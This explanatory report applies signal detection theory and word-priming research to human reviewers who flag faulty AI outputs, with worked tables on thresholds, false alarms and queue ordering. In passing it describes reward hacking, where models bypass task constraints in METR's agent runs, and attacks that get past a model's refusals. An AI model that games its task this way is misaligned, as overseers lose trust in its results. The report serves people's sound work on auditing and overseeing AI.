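# Repetition Priming and Response Bias in Human Reviewers of AI Outputs

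## The reviewing task and how to measure a reviewer's judgments

Repetition priming is a change in how a person handles an item after encountering the same item or a similar one. Psychologists have studied it mostly with words, pictures and simple shapes, but it is also relevant to the newer work of auditing AI systems. Auditors read long runs of model outputs and flag the bad ones, so nearly every judgment they make comes a minute or two after a judgment about something similar.

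Suppose a reviewer checking a chatbot's answers to medical questions flags a citation to a journal article that does not exist. She then reads fifty more answers. A few contain invented references, but most contain real ones, some of which look odd because an author's name is misspelled or she has never heard of the journal. Over the first several of these answers, she flags more citations than she would have after an answer with no invented references. She may have become better at telling invented references from real ones. Or she may only have become more willing to flag, in which case she will catch some more invented references but also flag some real ones.

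### How people review model outputs

Several kinds of work produce queues like hers. Safety researchers read transcripts, which record everything a model wrote, the tools it called and what those tools returned. Red-teamers try to provoke a model into misbehaving, and someone must then grade the results. Contract workers apply a content policy to single outputs or pick the better of two answers.

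In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to read some transcripts by hand, then build a scanner (an automated detector, often itself a language model), and then check its verdicts against human labels. The group includes staff of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its US counterpart CAISI and the evaluation organisation METR. The first reading can be brief, and UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* calls for "at least a few samples". Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing transcripts at random or on purpose, for instance runs that barely passed, hit a limit or succeeded suspiciously fast. They also advise oversampling rare but serious categories and keeping notes on failure patterns.

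For the checking stage, they advise that raters should ideally be blind to the scanner's outputs and to the result the researcher hopes for. They also advise researchers who label their own data to shuffle it, because an item's position can affect its rating. Shuffling is sensible, but it only spreads the effects of order over the sample and doesn't stop one transcript from affecting how the next is judged.

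Reviewers often receive outputs that someone has already filtered. METR (2025) built a dataset called MALT from 10,919 runs of AI agents, and its staff and contractors read 2,690 of them. To find reward hacking, where a model bypasses or ignores the constraints of its task, METR looked for anomalous scores, searched for keywords such as "exploit" and "hack", and had a model classify some transcripts. A person then read every suspect run. Of the runs that people read, 1,676 showed a behaviour of interest (mostly because METR had prompted the model to misbehave) and 1,014 were benign, so anyone reading through such a mixture will usually have seen a bad example recently.

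Graders of safety tests work on smaller samples. For *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), a single annotator labelled 150 responses without seeing the automated labels. The annotator agreed with the automated label on 93 of 100 randomly drawn responses, but on only 15 of 25 that the automated judge had labelled either a safe response or a failure of comprehension. The hard calls are the ambiguous responses, where the label depends on how readily a reviewer flags.

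Policy labelling can involve longer sequences. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a test of AI judges on spoken dialogue, gave raters a survey of 160 examples to check for safety concerns. The instructions were to consider every turn of each dialogue, in both audio and transcript, before labelling it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's feedback platforms before April 2026. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations as well as rate fixed sets of answers.

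### Signal detection theory

Researchers use signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, to distinguish a reviewer who is better at telling good outputs from bad ones from a reviewer who is just readier to flag outputs. The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer an impression of wrongness, which can be weak, strong or anything in between. The strength of this impression is called the evidence. Outputs that should be flagged under the review's rules (failures) produce more evidence on average than the others (clean outputs). But the evidence varies within each group, so a real article with a peculiar title can look more suspicious than a well-made fake.

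A plot of how often each level of evidence occurs shows two overlapping bell curves, one for clean outputs and one, further to the right, for failures. Where the curves overlap, the reviewer can't be sure from her impression alone whether an output is a failure, however careful she is. She therefore needs a threshold, also called a criterion, which is the amount of evidence at which she flags an output.

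The threshold divides both curves, giving four possible outcomes. A failure above the threshold is a hit, and one below it is a miss. A clean output above the threshold is a false alarm, and one below it is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of failures she flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean outputs she flags. These two rates determine the other two, since the miss rate is one minus the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate is one minus the false-alarm rate.

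Some review schemes make the threshold explicit. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) had five people grade agent transcripts for flaws in the tests, such as leaked answers or broken tools. A grade of 0 meant no evidence of a flaw, 1 potential evidence, 2 a clear violation and 3 a violation that changed whether the agent passed. For the yes-or-no analysis, a grade of 2 or more counted as a flag. Ambiguous transcripts usually got a 1. If a grader starts giving 2s to the sort of transcript she gave a 1 an hour earlier, her threshold has dropped.

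Two formulas separate the reviewer's ability from her readiness. Both use the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The first, pronounced "d prime", measures sensitivity, or how well the reviewer tells failures from clean outputs. (Medical writers use "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone.) The second measures response bias, or how readily she flags outputs, independent of her sensitivity.

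We can check the formulas by setting the mean of the clean curve at 0, the mean of the failure curve at d′, both standard deviations at 1, and the threshold at k. Then z(hit rate) is d′ − k and z(false-alarm rate) is −k. Subtracting the second from the first cancels k and leaves d′. Adding them, halving the sum and changing the sign gives c = k − d′/2, the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. A reviewer with c = 0 has no bias either way, and a lower c means she is more ready to flag.

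Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, uses a memory test to show why ordinary accuracy is an inadequate measure. Two participants distinguish old faces from new ones equally well (d′ = 2 for both), but the second says "old" more readily (c = −1, compared with 0 for the first). The first recognises 84% of the faces he has seen before and wrongly "recognises" 16% of new ones, while the second's rates are 98% and 50%. On an even mix of old and new faces, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, so accuracy alone would wrongly suggest that the first has the better memory.

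### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer of AI outputs has a d′ of 2 and reviews a batch of 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are failures. With her threshold at 1.5, measured from the mean of the clean outputs, she flags 69% of the failures and 6.7% of the clean outputs. If her threshold falls to 1.0, she flags 84% of the failures and 15.9% of the clean outputs. The table adds a third case, in which her threshold stays at 1.5 and her sensitivity improves.

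| Case | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Failures caught (of 20) | Clean outputs flagged (of 980) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 1.5 | 69% | 6.7% | 13.8 | 65 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Threshold falls to 1.0 | 84% | 15.9% | 16.8 | 155 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Threshold at 1.5, better sensitivity | 84% | 6.7% | 16.8 | 65 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

With the lower threshold, she catches 3 more failures but raises about 90 more false alarms, and she is no better at the task. With better sensitivity, she would catch the same 3 failures without the extra false alarms. The second and third rows look the same if you count only the failures caught.

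The reviewer demands as much evidence in the third row as in the first, but c, in the last column, falls from 0.50 to 0.25 because the midpoint between the curves has moved away from the clean outputs. A lower c alone is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer has relaxed her standard, and c should be interpreted together with d′ and the raw false-alarm rate.

Percent correct is also a misleading measure here. It drops from about 93% to 84% when the threshold falls, yet a reviewer who flagged nothing would score 98%.

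Real reviews are harder to measure than this, partly because both formulas need an answer key, and in an audit the human label usually is the answer key. Mohl and colleagues, who scored their scanners against human grades, concede that graders often disagreed for good reasons and may all have missed some failures. An experimenter can get around this by planting known failures, though this makes the task somewhat less realistic.

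Failures are also scarce. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed violations to estimate a scanner's hit rate, and calculated that they would have to screen some 1,000 transcripts by hand if one in ten contained a violation. They oversampled transcripts that the scanners had flagged and still found the target hard to reach. The same problem arises with a human reviewer. Suppose an experimenter collects 1,000 judgments made just after a flagged example and 1,000 made after a clean output, with 20 failures in each set and the rates from the first two rows of the table. The 15-point gain in hit rate is barely larger than its standard error of 13 points, while the 9-point rise in false alarms is more than six times its standard error. With so few failures, the experimenter can see clearly that the reviewer is flagging more clean outputs but learn little about whether she is catching more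 bad ones.

In a short run, a reviewer is more likely to catch every failure or raise no false alarms, and in either case z is infinite and d′ has no value. Wixted gives a standard correction, which treats the hit rate as (N − 0.5)/N when the reviewer catches all N failures, and the false-alarm rate as 0.5/N when the reviewer raises no false alarms on N clean outputs. For the fifty answers in the opening case, which might contain one or two invented citations, the corrected result is too unreliable to use.

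Finally, the formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide. Failures range from glaring to subtle, so their curve could well be wider. If its standard deviation were 1.5 instead of 1, with the same means, lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1.0 would reduce the computed d′ from 1.83 to 1.67 even though the reviewer's ability had not changed. Wixted's remedies are measures that allow unequal widths, or the area under the curve that plots hit rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. Graded ratings like the 0-to-3 scale provide several points on that curve, while yes-or-no ratings provide only one.

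The problem mostly doesn't arise in preference labelling. A rater who must say which of two answers is better picks the one that gives the stronger impression, so she has no threshold to lower, as Wixted points out for forced choices in general. The discussion below therefore covers reviewers who judge outputs one at a time.

### What counts as priming

In this report, repetition priming means any change, good or bad, in how a person handles an item because of an earlier encounter with the same or a similar item. Psychologists often define it more narrowly, as a faster or more accurate response to something repeated, but that definition assumes repetition helps. The earlier item is called the prime, and in this setting it is usually a flagged output. The person need not notice the influence, and patients with amnesia show repetition priming for items they remember poorly. Repetition priming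 differs from the "behavioural priming" that became notorious after 2012, when other laboratories failed to reproduce findings such as people walking more slowly after reading words about old age.

Other things, such as fatigue, also change a reviewer's judgments over a session. Fatigue builds with time on the task, whatever the last output contained. By the forty-fifth answer, the reviewer may be skimming whether or not the forty-fourth was a failure. An experimenter can control for fatigue by comparing judgments made at the same position in the queue, some after a failure and some after a clean output.

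Anchoring on an AI verdict occurs when a score displayed beside an item pulls the reviewer's judgment towards it. In the benchmark audit by Mohl and colleagues, reviewers graded 770 transcripts without the scanners and 742 with the scanners' outputs available. With the outputs available, a reviewer could drift towards the scanner's grade even on the first transcript of the day, when no earlier item could have primed her. Without them, this anchoring was impossible, but one transcript could still affect a reviewer's judgment of the next. Comparing the two groups would not measure anchoring cleanly, because they contained different tasks and the second was deliberately rich in flagged transcripts. Blinding raters to automated labels, as Dubois and colleagues recommend, protects them against anchoring but not priming.

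Learning a rule is harder to separate from priming, because a single example can do both. The fabricated citation may teach the reviewer that invented references tend to carry identifiers that lead nowhere, so she starts looking them up. This check will still work next week, she can explain it to a colleague, and it should legitimately raise her d′. Taking notes on failure patterns encourages this kind of learning. Priming in the sense used here is temporary and depends on how closely the next item resembles the last, so a delay or a stretch of unrelated outputs should weaken the priming but not the rule.

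Two explanations remain for how the flagged citation affects the reviewer's next judgments. It may make her better at perceiving similar failures, in which case the curves move apart, d′ rises, and she catches more invented references without objecting to more real ones. Or it may temporarily lower her threshold while the curves stay where they are, so that hits and false alarms rise together. The second explanation is simpler because it doesn't require a new skill to appear within a minute of seeing one bad output. But its basic form assumes a single threshold for every kind of failure, and a reviewer who has just caught an invented citation may become more willing to flag citations but not other kinds of failure.

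## How a lowered threshold can look like better detection

### Morton's logogen model

The idea of a separate threshold for each kind of thing comes from research on reading. Morton (1969), in *Interaction of Information in Word Recognition*, proposed that a person has a detector, called a logogen, for every word she knows. A logogen keeps a running count of the evidence for its word, from the letters or sounds and from the meaning of the sentence so far. When the count passes a threshold, the word becomes available, and the person can say it or know that she has read it.

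For example, Morton used the unfinished sentence "Coming in, he took off his ____" in his early experiments. The words "took off" suggest clothing, which raises the counts for "coat" and "hat" before the last word appears, so the reader needs less evidence from the print to recognise either. The counts also fluctuate at random, and Morton assumed that the fluctuations roughly follow the same bell curve for every word. Each of a person's thousands of logogens therefore works like a reviewer with a single threshold.

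After someone encounters a word, its count returns to normal within about a second, because otherwise words that sound like the last few would keep coming to mind. Its threshold falls when the word becomes available and recovers much more slowly, to a level slightly below where it started. Morton originally added this property to explain why people trying to identify hard-to-read words often wrongly gave answers they had already given in the experiment. He then used it to explain why common words are easier to make out in noise, since frequent encounters would leave their thresholds permanently low.

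Morton found a full signal detection treatment of the model too difficult, so he used a simpler rule from the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce. Each candidate word has a strength, and the chance that a reader answers with it is its strength divided by the total for all the candidates. Suppose there are five candidates with a strength of 1 each, and a blurred glimpse of the right word multiplies its strength by 4. The reader will be right with probability 4/(4 + 4), or 50%. If a recent encounter with a word multiplies its strength by 3, then with an equally informative glimpse the probability rises to 12/(12 + 4), or 75%, when she recently met the right word, and falls to 4/(4 + 3 + 3), or 40%, when she recently met one of the other four.

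Morton found the same pattern in an experiment by Rubenstein and Pollack, whose participants guessed the missing word of a sentence and then heard it through noise. Where 47% had guessed correctly, he estimated that in the loudest noise those participants identified the word 94% of the time and the rest only 24% of the time. The 24% is lower than the 47% the whole group had scored by guessing alone. This fits the model, but participants who had guessed correctly could also have scored well by repeating their guess, so the result doesn't show that they heard the word any better.

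In a later history of the model, Morton writes that it is "very simple and very powerful – but it is wrong!" He objects to how he had connected its parts. Under the 1969 version, encountering or producing a word in any way should have made it easier to read later. But when people produced a word by naming a picture or answering a definition, they were no better at reading it afterwards. Reading the word did help, even when they first saw it handwritten and later typed. Morton therefore gave reading and hearing separate sets of detectors. If reviewers work similarly, a flagged example should affect them mainly through what they saw in it and less through pressing the "flag" button.

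We are assuming that reviewers have separate detectors for invented citations, leaked passwords and other kinds of failure. They may not, since kinds of failure are much looser categories than words, and a reviewer may have met only a few examples of each. But a model with several thresholds lets us work out what happens to d′ when only one of them falls.

### Norris's criterion-bias argument

Psychologists took up that question because they disagreed about whether the meaning of one word can change how people perceive the next. If it can't, perception is "modular", meaning that it works without using general knowledge. Signal detection theory seemed to offer a test. If reading "bread" improved perception of "butter", d′ should rise, and if it only made people more willing to report a word, c should fall.

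Bernstein, Bissonnette and Welch (1990), in *Perceptual and response interactions in semantic priming*, describe an early version of this test by Farah. She concluded that related meanings shift the criterion, while cues to physical properties, such as where a word will appear, improve discrimination. Their own results mostly supported her conclusion about meaning. When two strings of letters were related, participants were more willing to call them words but showed little sign of perceiving them better. But in 1993 Rhodes, Parkin and Tremewan found that related meanings did change d′, and following Farah's reasoning, they inferred that meaning affects perception.

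Norris argued in *Signal detection theory and modularity* (1995) that this inference fails. In his earlier model, from *Word recognition* (1986), perceptual analysis first picks out the words that might match what the person has seen, and a checking stage then adjusts how much evidence some of them need. Since the adjustment comes after the perceptual analysis, it can't improve the evidence. Norris simulated models of this type and obtained the same d′ effects that Rhodes and colleagues had taken as evidence against modularity.

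This is possible because d′ treats a person's answers as though they came from one detector with one threshold. In these experiments, she usually decides whether a string of letters is a word, and she can answer "yes" if any of her detectors fires. The experimenter sees only the "yes". A hit may come from the right detector or, by luck, from a wrong one, and a false alarm can come from any of them. Lowering one threshold therefore greatly raises the hit rate for one set of words, while the false-alarm rate still depends on all the detectors.

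### A reviewer with two detectors

A reviewer of AI outputs can produce the same effect with only two detectors. Suppose one responds to failures of kind A, such as invented citations, and the other to failures of kind B, such as dangerous dosage advice. On clean outputs, the evidence in each detector has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A failure raises the mean to 2 in its own detector and leaves the other at 0, so the true separation is 2 for both kinds. The detectors fluctuate independently, and the reviewer flags an output if the evidence in either one exceeds its threshold of 2.

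On a clean output, each detector stays silent 97.7% of the time. Both stay silent 0.977 × 0.977 = 95.5% of the time, so she raises false alarms on 4.5% of clean outputs. On a failure of kind A, detector A stays silent half the time and detector B 97.7% of the time. She misses it when both are silent, which happens 0.5 × 0.977 = 49% of the time, so her hit rate is 51%. The formula gives a d′ of 1.72. The figures for kind B are the same by symmetry.

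Now she flags an invented citation, and detector A's threshold falls to 1.5. The table shows the result and a third case in which both thresholds fall.

| Threshold for A | Threshold for B | False-alarm rate | Hit rate, A | Measured d′, A | Hit rate, B | Measured d′, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.5% | 51% | 1.72 | 51% | 1.72 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.8% | 70% | 1.87 | 53% | 1.44 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 12.9% | 71% | 1.69 | 71% | 1.69 |

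In the second row, the evidence is the same as before, but she seems to have become better at detecting invented citations and worse at detecting bad dosage advice. An experimenter who measured only kind A would report a rise in sensitivity. In the third row, where both thresholds fall together, d′ hardly changes, as the standard theory predicts. The misleading result therefore depends on the drop being selective.

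The measured d′ for kind A rises because the formula uses a false-alarm rate that combines both detectors. Detector A's false alarms almost triple, from 2.3% to 6.7% of clean outputs, but detector B's stay at 2.3%, so the combined rate only about doubles. The formula therefore understates the increase in false alarms that accompanies the extra hits on A. The error is reversed for kind B, whose measured d′ falls because its hits barely change while the combined rate includes all the false alarms that detector A has added.

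In a batch of 980 clean outputs and 10 failures of each kind, a reviewer with the lower threshold would catch about two more failures and raise about 42 more false alarms. If the experimenter pooled the two kinds, d′ would fall from 1.72 to 1.65. The same drop in threshold can therefore look like a gain, a loss or almost no change in detection, depending on which failures the experimenter counts.

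The bias measure, c, is no more reliable. It falls from 0.83 to 0.42 for kind A and from 0.83 to 0.63 for kind B, although the reviewer requires as much evidence of B as before.

Asking the reviewer to name every kind of failure she thinks a flagged output contains partly solves this problem. The experimenter can then compare how often she reports kind A on failures of kind A and on clean outputs. In this example, those rates are 50% and 2.3% before the prime and 69% and 6.7% after it, so d′ is 2.0 both times. If the invented citation had improved the evidence, d′ would have risen. The method works only if the reviewer's labels match the detectors that fired, and people who flag something as "just wrong" may not know which detector did.

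### Other explanations for a higher d′

Norris's argument shows that a change in criteria alone can produce a d′ effect, but not that it is always the cause. Other models can produce the same effect in other ways. In *More than meets the eye*, Masson and Borowsky (1998) found that related primes raised measured sensitivity in two different tasks, in one of them even when the primes were line drawings. They reproduced the results with a neural network model in which perception and meaning contributed independently to identifying the word. In such a model, meaning adds information without making the letters any clearer. The model also predicted the outcomes of two other methods that researchers had used to argue for an effect on perception, so d′ isn't the only measure with this weakness.

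*Criterion bias and search sequence bias in word recognition* (1981) provides evidence against the view that a lowered threshold explains all priming. In one task, people had to say whether a string was a word, a misspelled word or a nonword, and they could not answer correctly until they had checked every letter. A lower threshold lets people stop early, so it should not have helped them. Priming still had a clear effect for both words and misspelled words. However, a lower threshold could have effects other than letting people stop early.

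In *Signal detection theory analyses of semantic priming in word recognition*, Pastore, Skelly and colleagues (2003) objected to researchers citing Norris's simulation as strong evidence that moving a criterion can change perceptual sensitivity and that signal detection theory is unsuitable for complex tasks. They analysed Norris's model with an ideal observer, a hypothetical judge who makes the best possible use of the evidence. In their analysis, a prime related to the target doesn't directly alter sensitivity, but an unrelated prime reduces it, only by raising the false-alarm rate.

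The second of these results is easy to see in the two-detector example, where priming A leaves hits on B almost unchanged and nearly doubles the false alarms. The first is harder to see, because the measured d′ for A rises by 0.15. That rise comes entirely from how the formula pools the false alarms, since the separation inside detector A never changes. On that reading, Pastore and colleagues disagree with Norris less about what the model does than about whether to call the outcome a change in sensitivity.

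Their analysis also shows a problem with the many priming experiments that compare related primes with unrelated ones. In the example, this would mean comparing A, at 1.87, with B, at 1.44, which gives an apparent benefit of 0.43. Only 0.15 of this is a gain over the unprimed reviewer, and the other 0.28 is a loss on B. An experimenter studying reviewers would need a baseline in which the earlier output was clean. Without one, most of the apparent benefit could come from worse detection of the unprimed kind of error.

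The reviewer's measured d′ starts at 1.72, although each detector has a true separation of 2, because she is watching for two kinds of failure and the irrelevant detector adds false alarms. If she knew that only kind A could occur, she could ignore detector B, and her measured d′ would be exactly 2 for A but zero for any failure of kind B that occurred anyway. A prime that tells her what to expect can therefore raise d′ without changing what she perceives. Pastore and colleagues describe Norris's model in similar terms, with related primes reducing uncertainty.

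### Thresholds that change from item to item

So far the reviewer has kept each threshold fixed while judging a batch. Goldinger (1998), in *Signal detection comparisons of phonemic and phonetic priming*, found that listeners don't always do this. He studied spoken words that followed similar-sounding words, and hoped to measure sensitivity and bias separately. But when the two words shared speech sounds, listeners varied their strategy from trial to trial. This affected hits and false alarms in a way that changed measured sensitivity, though their behaviour also showed signs of bias. Goldinger still thought signal detection methods could reveal priming if the researcher can predict what form the bias will take.

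A threshold that varies between outputs can change a reviewer's measured d′ even if her underlying sensitivity stays the same. For example, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 might lower her threshold from 1.5 to 1.0 for any output that resembles the last one she flagged. If 60% of failures and 10% of clean outputs resemble it, and resemblance within each group is independent of the strength of the other evidence, she will flag 78% of failures and 7.6% of clean outputs, for a measured d′ of 2.21. If 60% of clean outputs resemble it instead, her false-alarm rate will be 12.2% and her measured d′ will be 1.94.

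In the first case, the reviewer sorts the outputs better because she is using a useful clue, their resemblance to a recent failure. In the second, resemblance is not informative, and her shifting threshold only adds noise. She follows the same rule in both cases, so whether it helps depends on how many clean outputs look like the failure she has just seen. There may be many in a queue full of real references with odd titles.

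In *Bias effects in facilitatory phonological priming*, Norris, McQueen and Cutler (2002) found that listeners recognised "lamp" as a word faster after "ramp" than after "pink". When the researchers added misleading items that almost rhymed with the word before, such as the nonword "sulsh" after "bulk", this advantage shrank severely. Much of the original speed-up therefore seems to have come from a bias that depended on the mix of items. They measured speed rather than d′, but a test of reviewers could use the same manipulation by including clean outputs that closely resemble the flagged example.

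### Perceptual changes that look like bias

A change in perception can also be mistaken for a shifted threshold. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues simulated the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer with outward-pointing tails at its ends than with inward-pointing ones. Most researchers think the illusion changes what people see. The simulated observers judged whether lines of 5 and 7 cm were short or long, and always answered "long" when a line looked longer than 6 cm. The tails changed how long the lines looked but not this decision rule, yet the measure of response bias (c) changed and the measure of sensitivity (d′) did not.

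This happens because the illusion moves both curves in the same direction. Witt and colleagues set the standard deviation of perceived length at 1.2 cm. If outward tails add 0.8 cm to the apparent length of both lines and inward tails subtract 0.8 cm, the formulas give a d′ of 1.67 for both kinds of tails, but c is −0.67 with outward tails and 0.67 with inward tails. The distance between the curves stays the same, but their midpoint moves relative to the 6 cm rule. Witt and colleagues also simulated observers who saw the lines accurately but changed their rule, and got similar values of d′ and c.

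An invented citation could make every later citation look more suspicious to a reviewer, whether real or invented. If her impressions of wrongness all increase by 0.5, she will flag the same outputs as if her threshold had fallen by 0.5, so her hits and false alarms can't distinguish the two explanations. The difference could still matter in practice, because a reviewer whose impressions have shifted may sincerely report that she is applying the same standard as before.

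Witt and colleagues accept c as evidence about decisions in one type of experiment. If half the trials contain a faint flash and the other half contain nothing, an effect on how the flash looks can move only the curve for the flash trials, and it will show up in d′. Any change in c then comes from the decision. But the experiment must include trials with no signal of any kind, and calling short lines "absent" and long lines "present" doesn't meet that requirement. Reviewing model outputs doesn't either, because clean outputs contain citations, numbers and claims whose appearance a prime could alter.

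*Misrepresentations of signal detection theory and a model-free approach to human image classification* (Balakrishnan and MacDonald, 2001) reviewed experiments that varied how common each category of image was. It concluded that people seem to change how they take in the information rather than their decision criteria. If that is right, even the textbook case of a moving threshold is really a change in the evidence. Either way, a reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates measure how often she catches faulty outputs and how often she flags good ones, but explaining why those rates changed takes other kinds of data. Witt and colleagues suggest indirect measures, such as the actions people take, brain imaging, and designs that leave little room for response bias.

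### De facto sensitivity

Lowering only one threshold can be useful even if the evidence stays the same. If the reviewer with two detectors became less strict about everything, she would have to lower both thresholds to about 1.54 to catch 70% of invented citations, and she would then flag 12% of clean outputs. If she lowered only the threshold for invented citations, she would catch the same 70% and flag 8.8% of clean outputs. Someone who cared only about invented citations would reasonably say that lowering just that threshold made her better at finding them.

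This advantage could be called de facto sensitivity. In practice, the reviewer separates the primed kind of failure from clean outputs better than her general readiness to flag would allow, although she has no better evidence about any single output. Because she lowers her threshold for only one kind of failure, she catches fewer failures of the other kind than she would if she lowered both. If both thresholds were 1.54, she would also catch 70% of the dosage errors, instead of the 53% she catches with only the citation threshold lowered. If she also had to keep her false-alarm rate constant, she would need to become stricter about dosage advice, and would catch fewer dosage errors than before she saw the invented citation.

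## When a lowered threshold pays

### The best threshold

A reviewer who lowers her threshold misses fewer failures but raises more false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and on the prevalence, p, the share of failures among the outputs she reviews.

If an output gives her evidence x, she should flag it when

p × f(x) × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × g(x) × cost of a false alarm

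where f(x) and g(x) are the heights of the failure curve and the clean curve at x. In other words, she should flag when f(x)/g(x) is greater than

β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

For bell curves with means of 0 and d′ and standard deviations of 1, the ratio f(x)/g(x) works out as e raised to the power d′x − d′²/2. Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives the best threshold:

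x* = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the same rule without the first term, because they measure the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. They weight a miss by how much worse it is than a hit, and a false alarm by how much worse it is than a correct rejection.

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule is to flag any output with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being a failure. Prevalence changes how much evidence it takes to reach that probability, but not the probability itself. A recent failure doesn't make the next miss any worse, so it justifies a lower threshold only if it makes another failure more likely.

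By the same formula, if the odds of a failure rise by a factor of k, the best threshold falls by ln(k)/d′. In the earlier worked example, where d′ was 2, the drop from 1.5 to 1.0 is therefore right only if the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7, for example from a 2% chance to a 5% chance. A reviewer with a d′ of 1 can tell less from the output itself and should rely more on the odds, so a rise from 2% to 3.3% would justify the same drop.

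### Grouped and shuffled queues

Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2, and a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. She has 1,000 outputs to read, ten answers to each of 100 prompts, and about 20 of the outputs are failures. All the failures come from 20 of the prompts, whose answers fail one time in ten, and the other 80 prompts never produce a failure.

If the queue keeps each prompt's answers together, a failure means that she is on a bad prompt, and the next answer to it has a 10% chance of failing. If the queue is shuffled, the next output could come from any prompt, and its chance of failing is still about 2%. The table gives the expected cost of two thresholds in each situation, counting a false alarm as 1. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the equation used here, which finds the expected value of any threshold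 by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its value and adding up the results.

| Chance of failure | Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Cost per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.45 (best) | 71% | 7.4% | 189 |
| 2% | 0.60 | 92% | 27% | 301 |
| 10% | 1.45 | 71% | 7.4% | 647 |
| 10% | 0.60 (best) | 92% | 27% | 408 |

Lowering the threshold to 0.60 after a failure cuts the expected loss by about 37% in the grouped queue and raises it by about 60% in the shuffled one. The reviewer behaves identically in both queues, with a d′ of 2 throughout. The two thresholds give the same expected loss when the chance of failure is about 4.6%, so a recent failure has to more than double the usual 2% chance of another before a drop this large is worthwhile.

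This assumes she knows the last output was a failure, but usually she knows only that she flagged it. With her threshold at 1.45, she would flag about 14 failures and 72 clean outputs in the whole batch, so only about one flag in six is correct. After an unchecked flag, the next answer to the same prompt has about a 3.2% chance of failing. The best threshold is then about 1.2, and dropping to 0.60 would be worse than staying at 1.45, even in a grouped queue. The larger drop may be reasonable for invented citations, which are quick to confirm. It is harder to defend for something like a manipulative tone, where the reviewer has only her own impression to go on.

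Real queues can also be grouped in other ways, for example by attack or model version. An attack that gets past a model's refusals once may well do so again, so red-team results sorted by attack could resemble the grouped queue above. Sorting by model version would help if one version is much worse than the others, but not if they all fail at similar rates. The benefit depends on how much failure rates differ between groups, which an audit team could estimate from earlier labels before choosing an order.

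Grouping also creates a problem when the queue moves to a new prompt. The reason for a lower threshold no longer applies, but priming fades with time and intervening items, so the threshold may still be low when the next group begins. With ten answers per prompt, a threshold that took five outputs to recover would affect half of the next group.

Shuffling, which Dubois and colleagues recommend, removes the information that one failure carries about the next. Any drop in threshold caused by priming is then a mistake, unless the reviewer doesn't know the prevalence and is learning it from what she finds. If her estimate rests on the equivalent of 2 failures in 100 outputs, one more failure raises it from 2% to 3% and justifies lowering her threshold by 0.2. If it rests on the equivalent of 20 failures in 1,000, the justified drop is only about 0.02. A single failure in a shuffled queue therefore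 gives a new reviewer some reason to lower her threshold, but gives an experienced one almost none.

### Keeping false alarms constant

The calculation so far lets false alarms rise. Many teams couldn't allow that, because someone has to check every flag and time is limited.

With both thresholds at 2, the reviewer with two detectors flagged 4.5% of clean outputs and caught 51% of each kind of failure. If she lowers the threshold for invented citations (kind A) to 1.75 and must still flag only 4.5% of clean outputs, she has to raise the threshold for dosage errors (kind B) to about 2.57. She then catches 60% of the invented citations and 31% of the dosage errors.

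The reviewer's catch rate rises by 9 percentage points for kind A failures (invented citations) and falls by 20 for kind B. If misses of both kinds are equally harmful, the change helps only when more than about 69% of future failures are kind A. Out of 100 failures split evenly, she would catch 46 instead of 51. If 80 of the 100 were invented citations, she would catch 54.

The break-even share depends on how far she lowers A's threshold. It would be about 56% if she lowered it only to 1.9, and close to 50% for a tiny change. It also depends on how harmful each kind of miss is. Bad dosage advice can injure someone, and if missing it were three times as bad as missing an invented citation, about 87% of coming failures would have to be of kind A for the larger shift to break even.

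A queue sorted by prompt could easily meet these conditions, since a prompt asking for a reading list is likely to produce invented citations but very little dosage advice. A shuffled queue meets them only if one kind dominates the whole batch, and then the reviewer should favour that kind throughout, regardless of what she flagged last. If everyone on a team has seen the same example, they may all become stricter about kind B, which affects how much a second reviewer adds.

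### How well people track changing rates

A lowered threshold would help more reliably if people adjusted it to the actual chance of a failure. *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* (Norton, Acerbi et al., 2019) tested whether they do. Eleven observers sorted tilted ellipses into two overlapping categories, with the difficulty set to give a d′ of about 1.5. The probability of category A stayed fixed for 80 to 120 trials, then jumped to another value between 20% and 80%. The observers knew that it might change, but not when or by how much. They learned the right answer after every trial. In a second version, they rotated a line to show where they were placing their criterion, so the experimenters could track how it moved.

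The criterion moved in the right direction after the probabilities jumped, and a fixed criterion did not best describe any observer. But the criterion also kept shifting between jumps. The simplest model that fitted well was a running average in which each new trial counts for about a fifth of the estimate, combined with a constant pull towards 50:50. The average memory in this model was about 4.5 trials, although the probabilities changed only about every 100 trials. A more complicated model, in which observers reason correctly from wrong beliefs about the task, fitted equally well, so the experiment doesn't settle how people arrive at their criterion.

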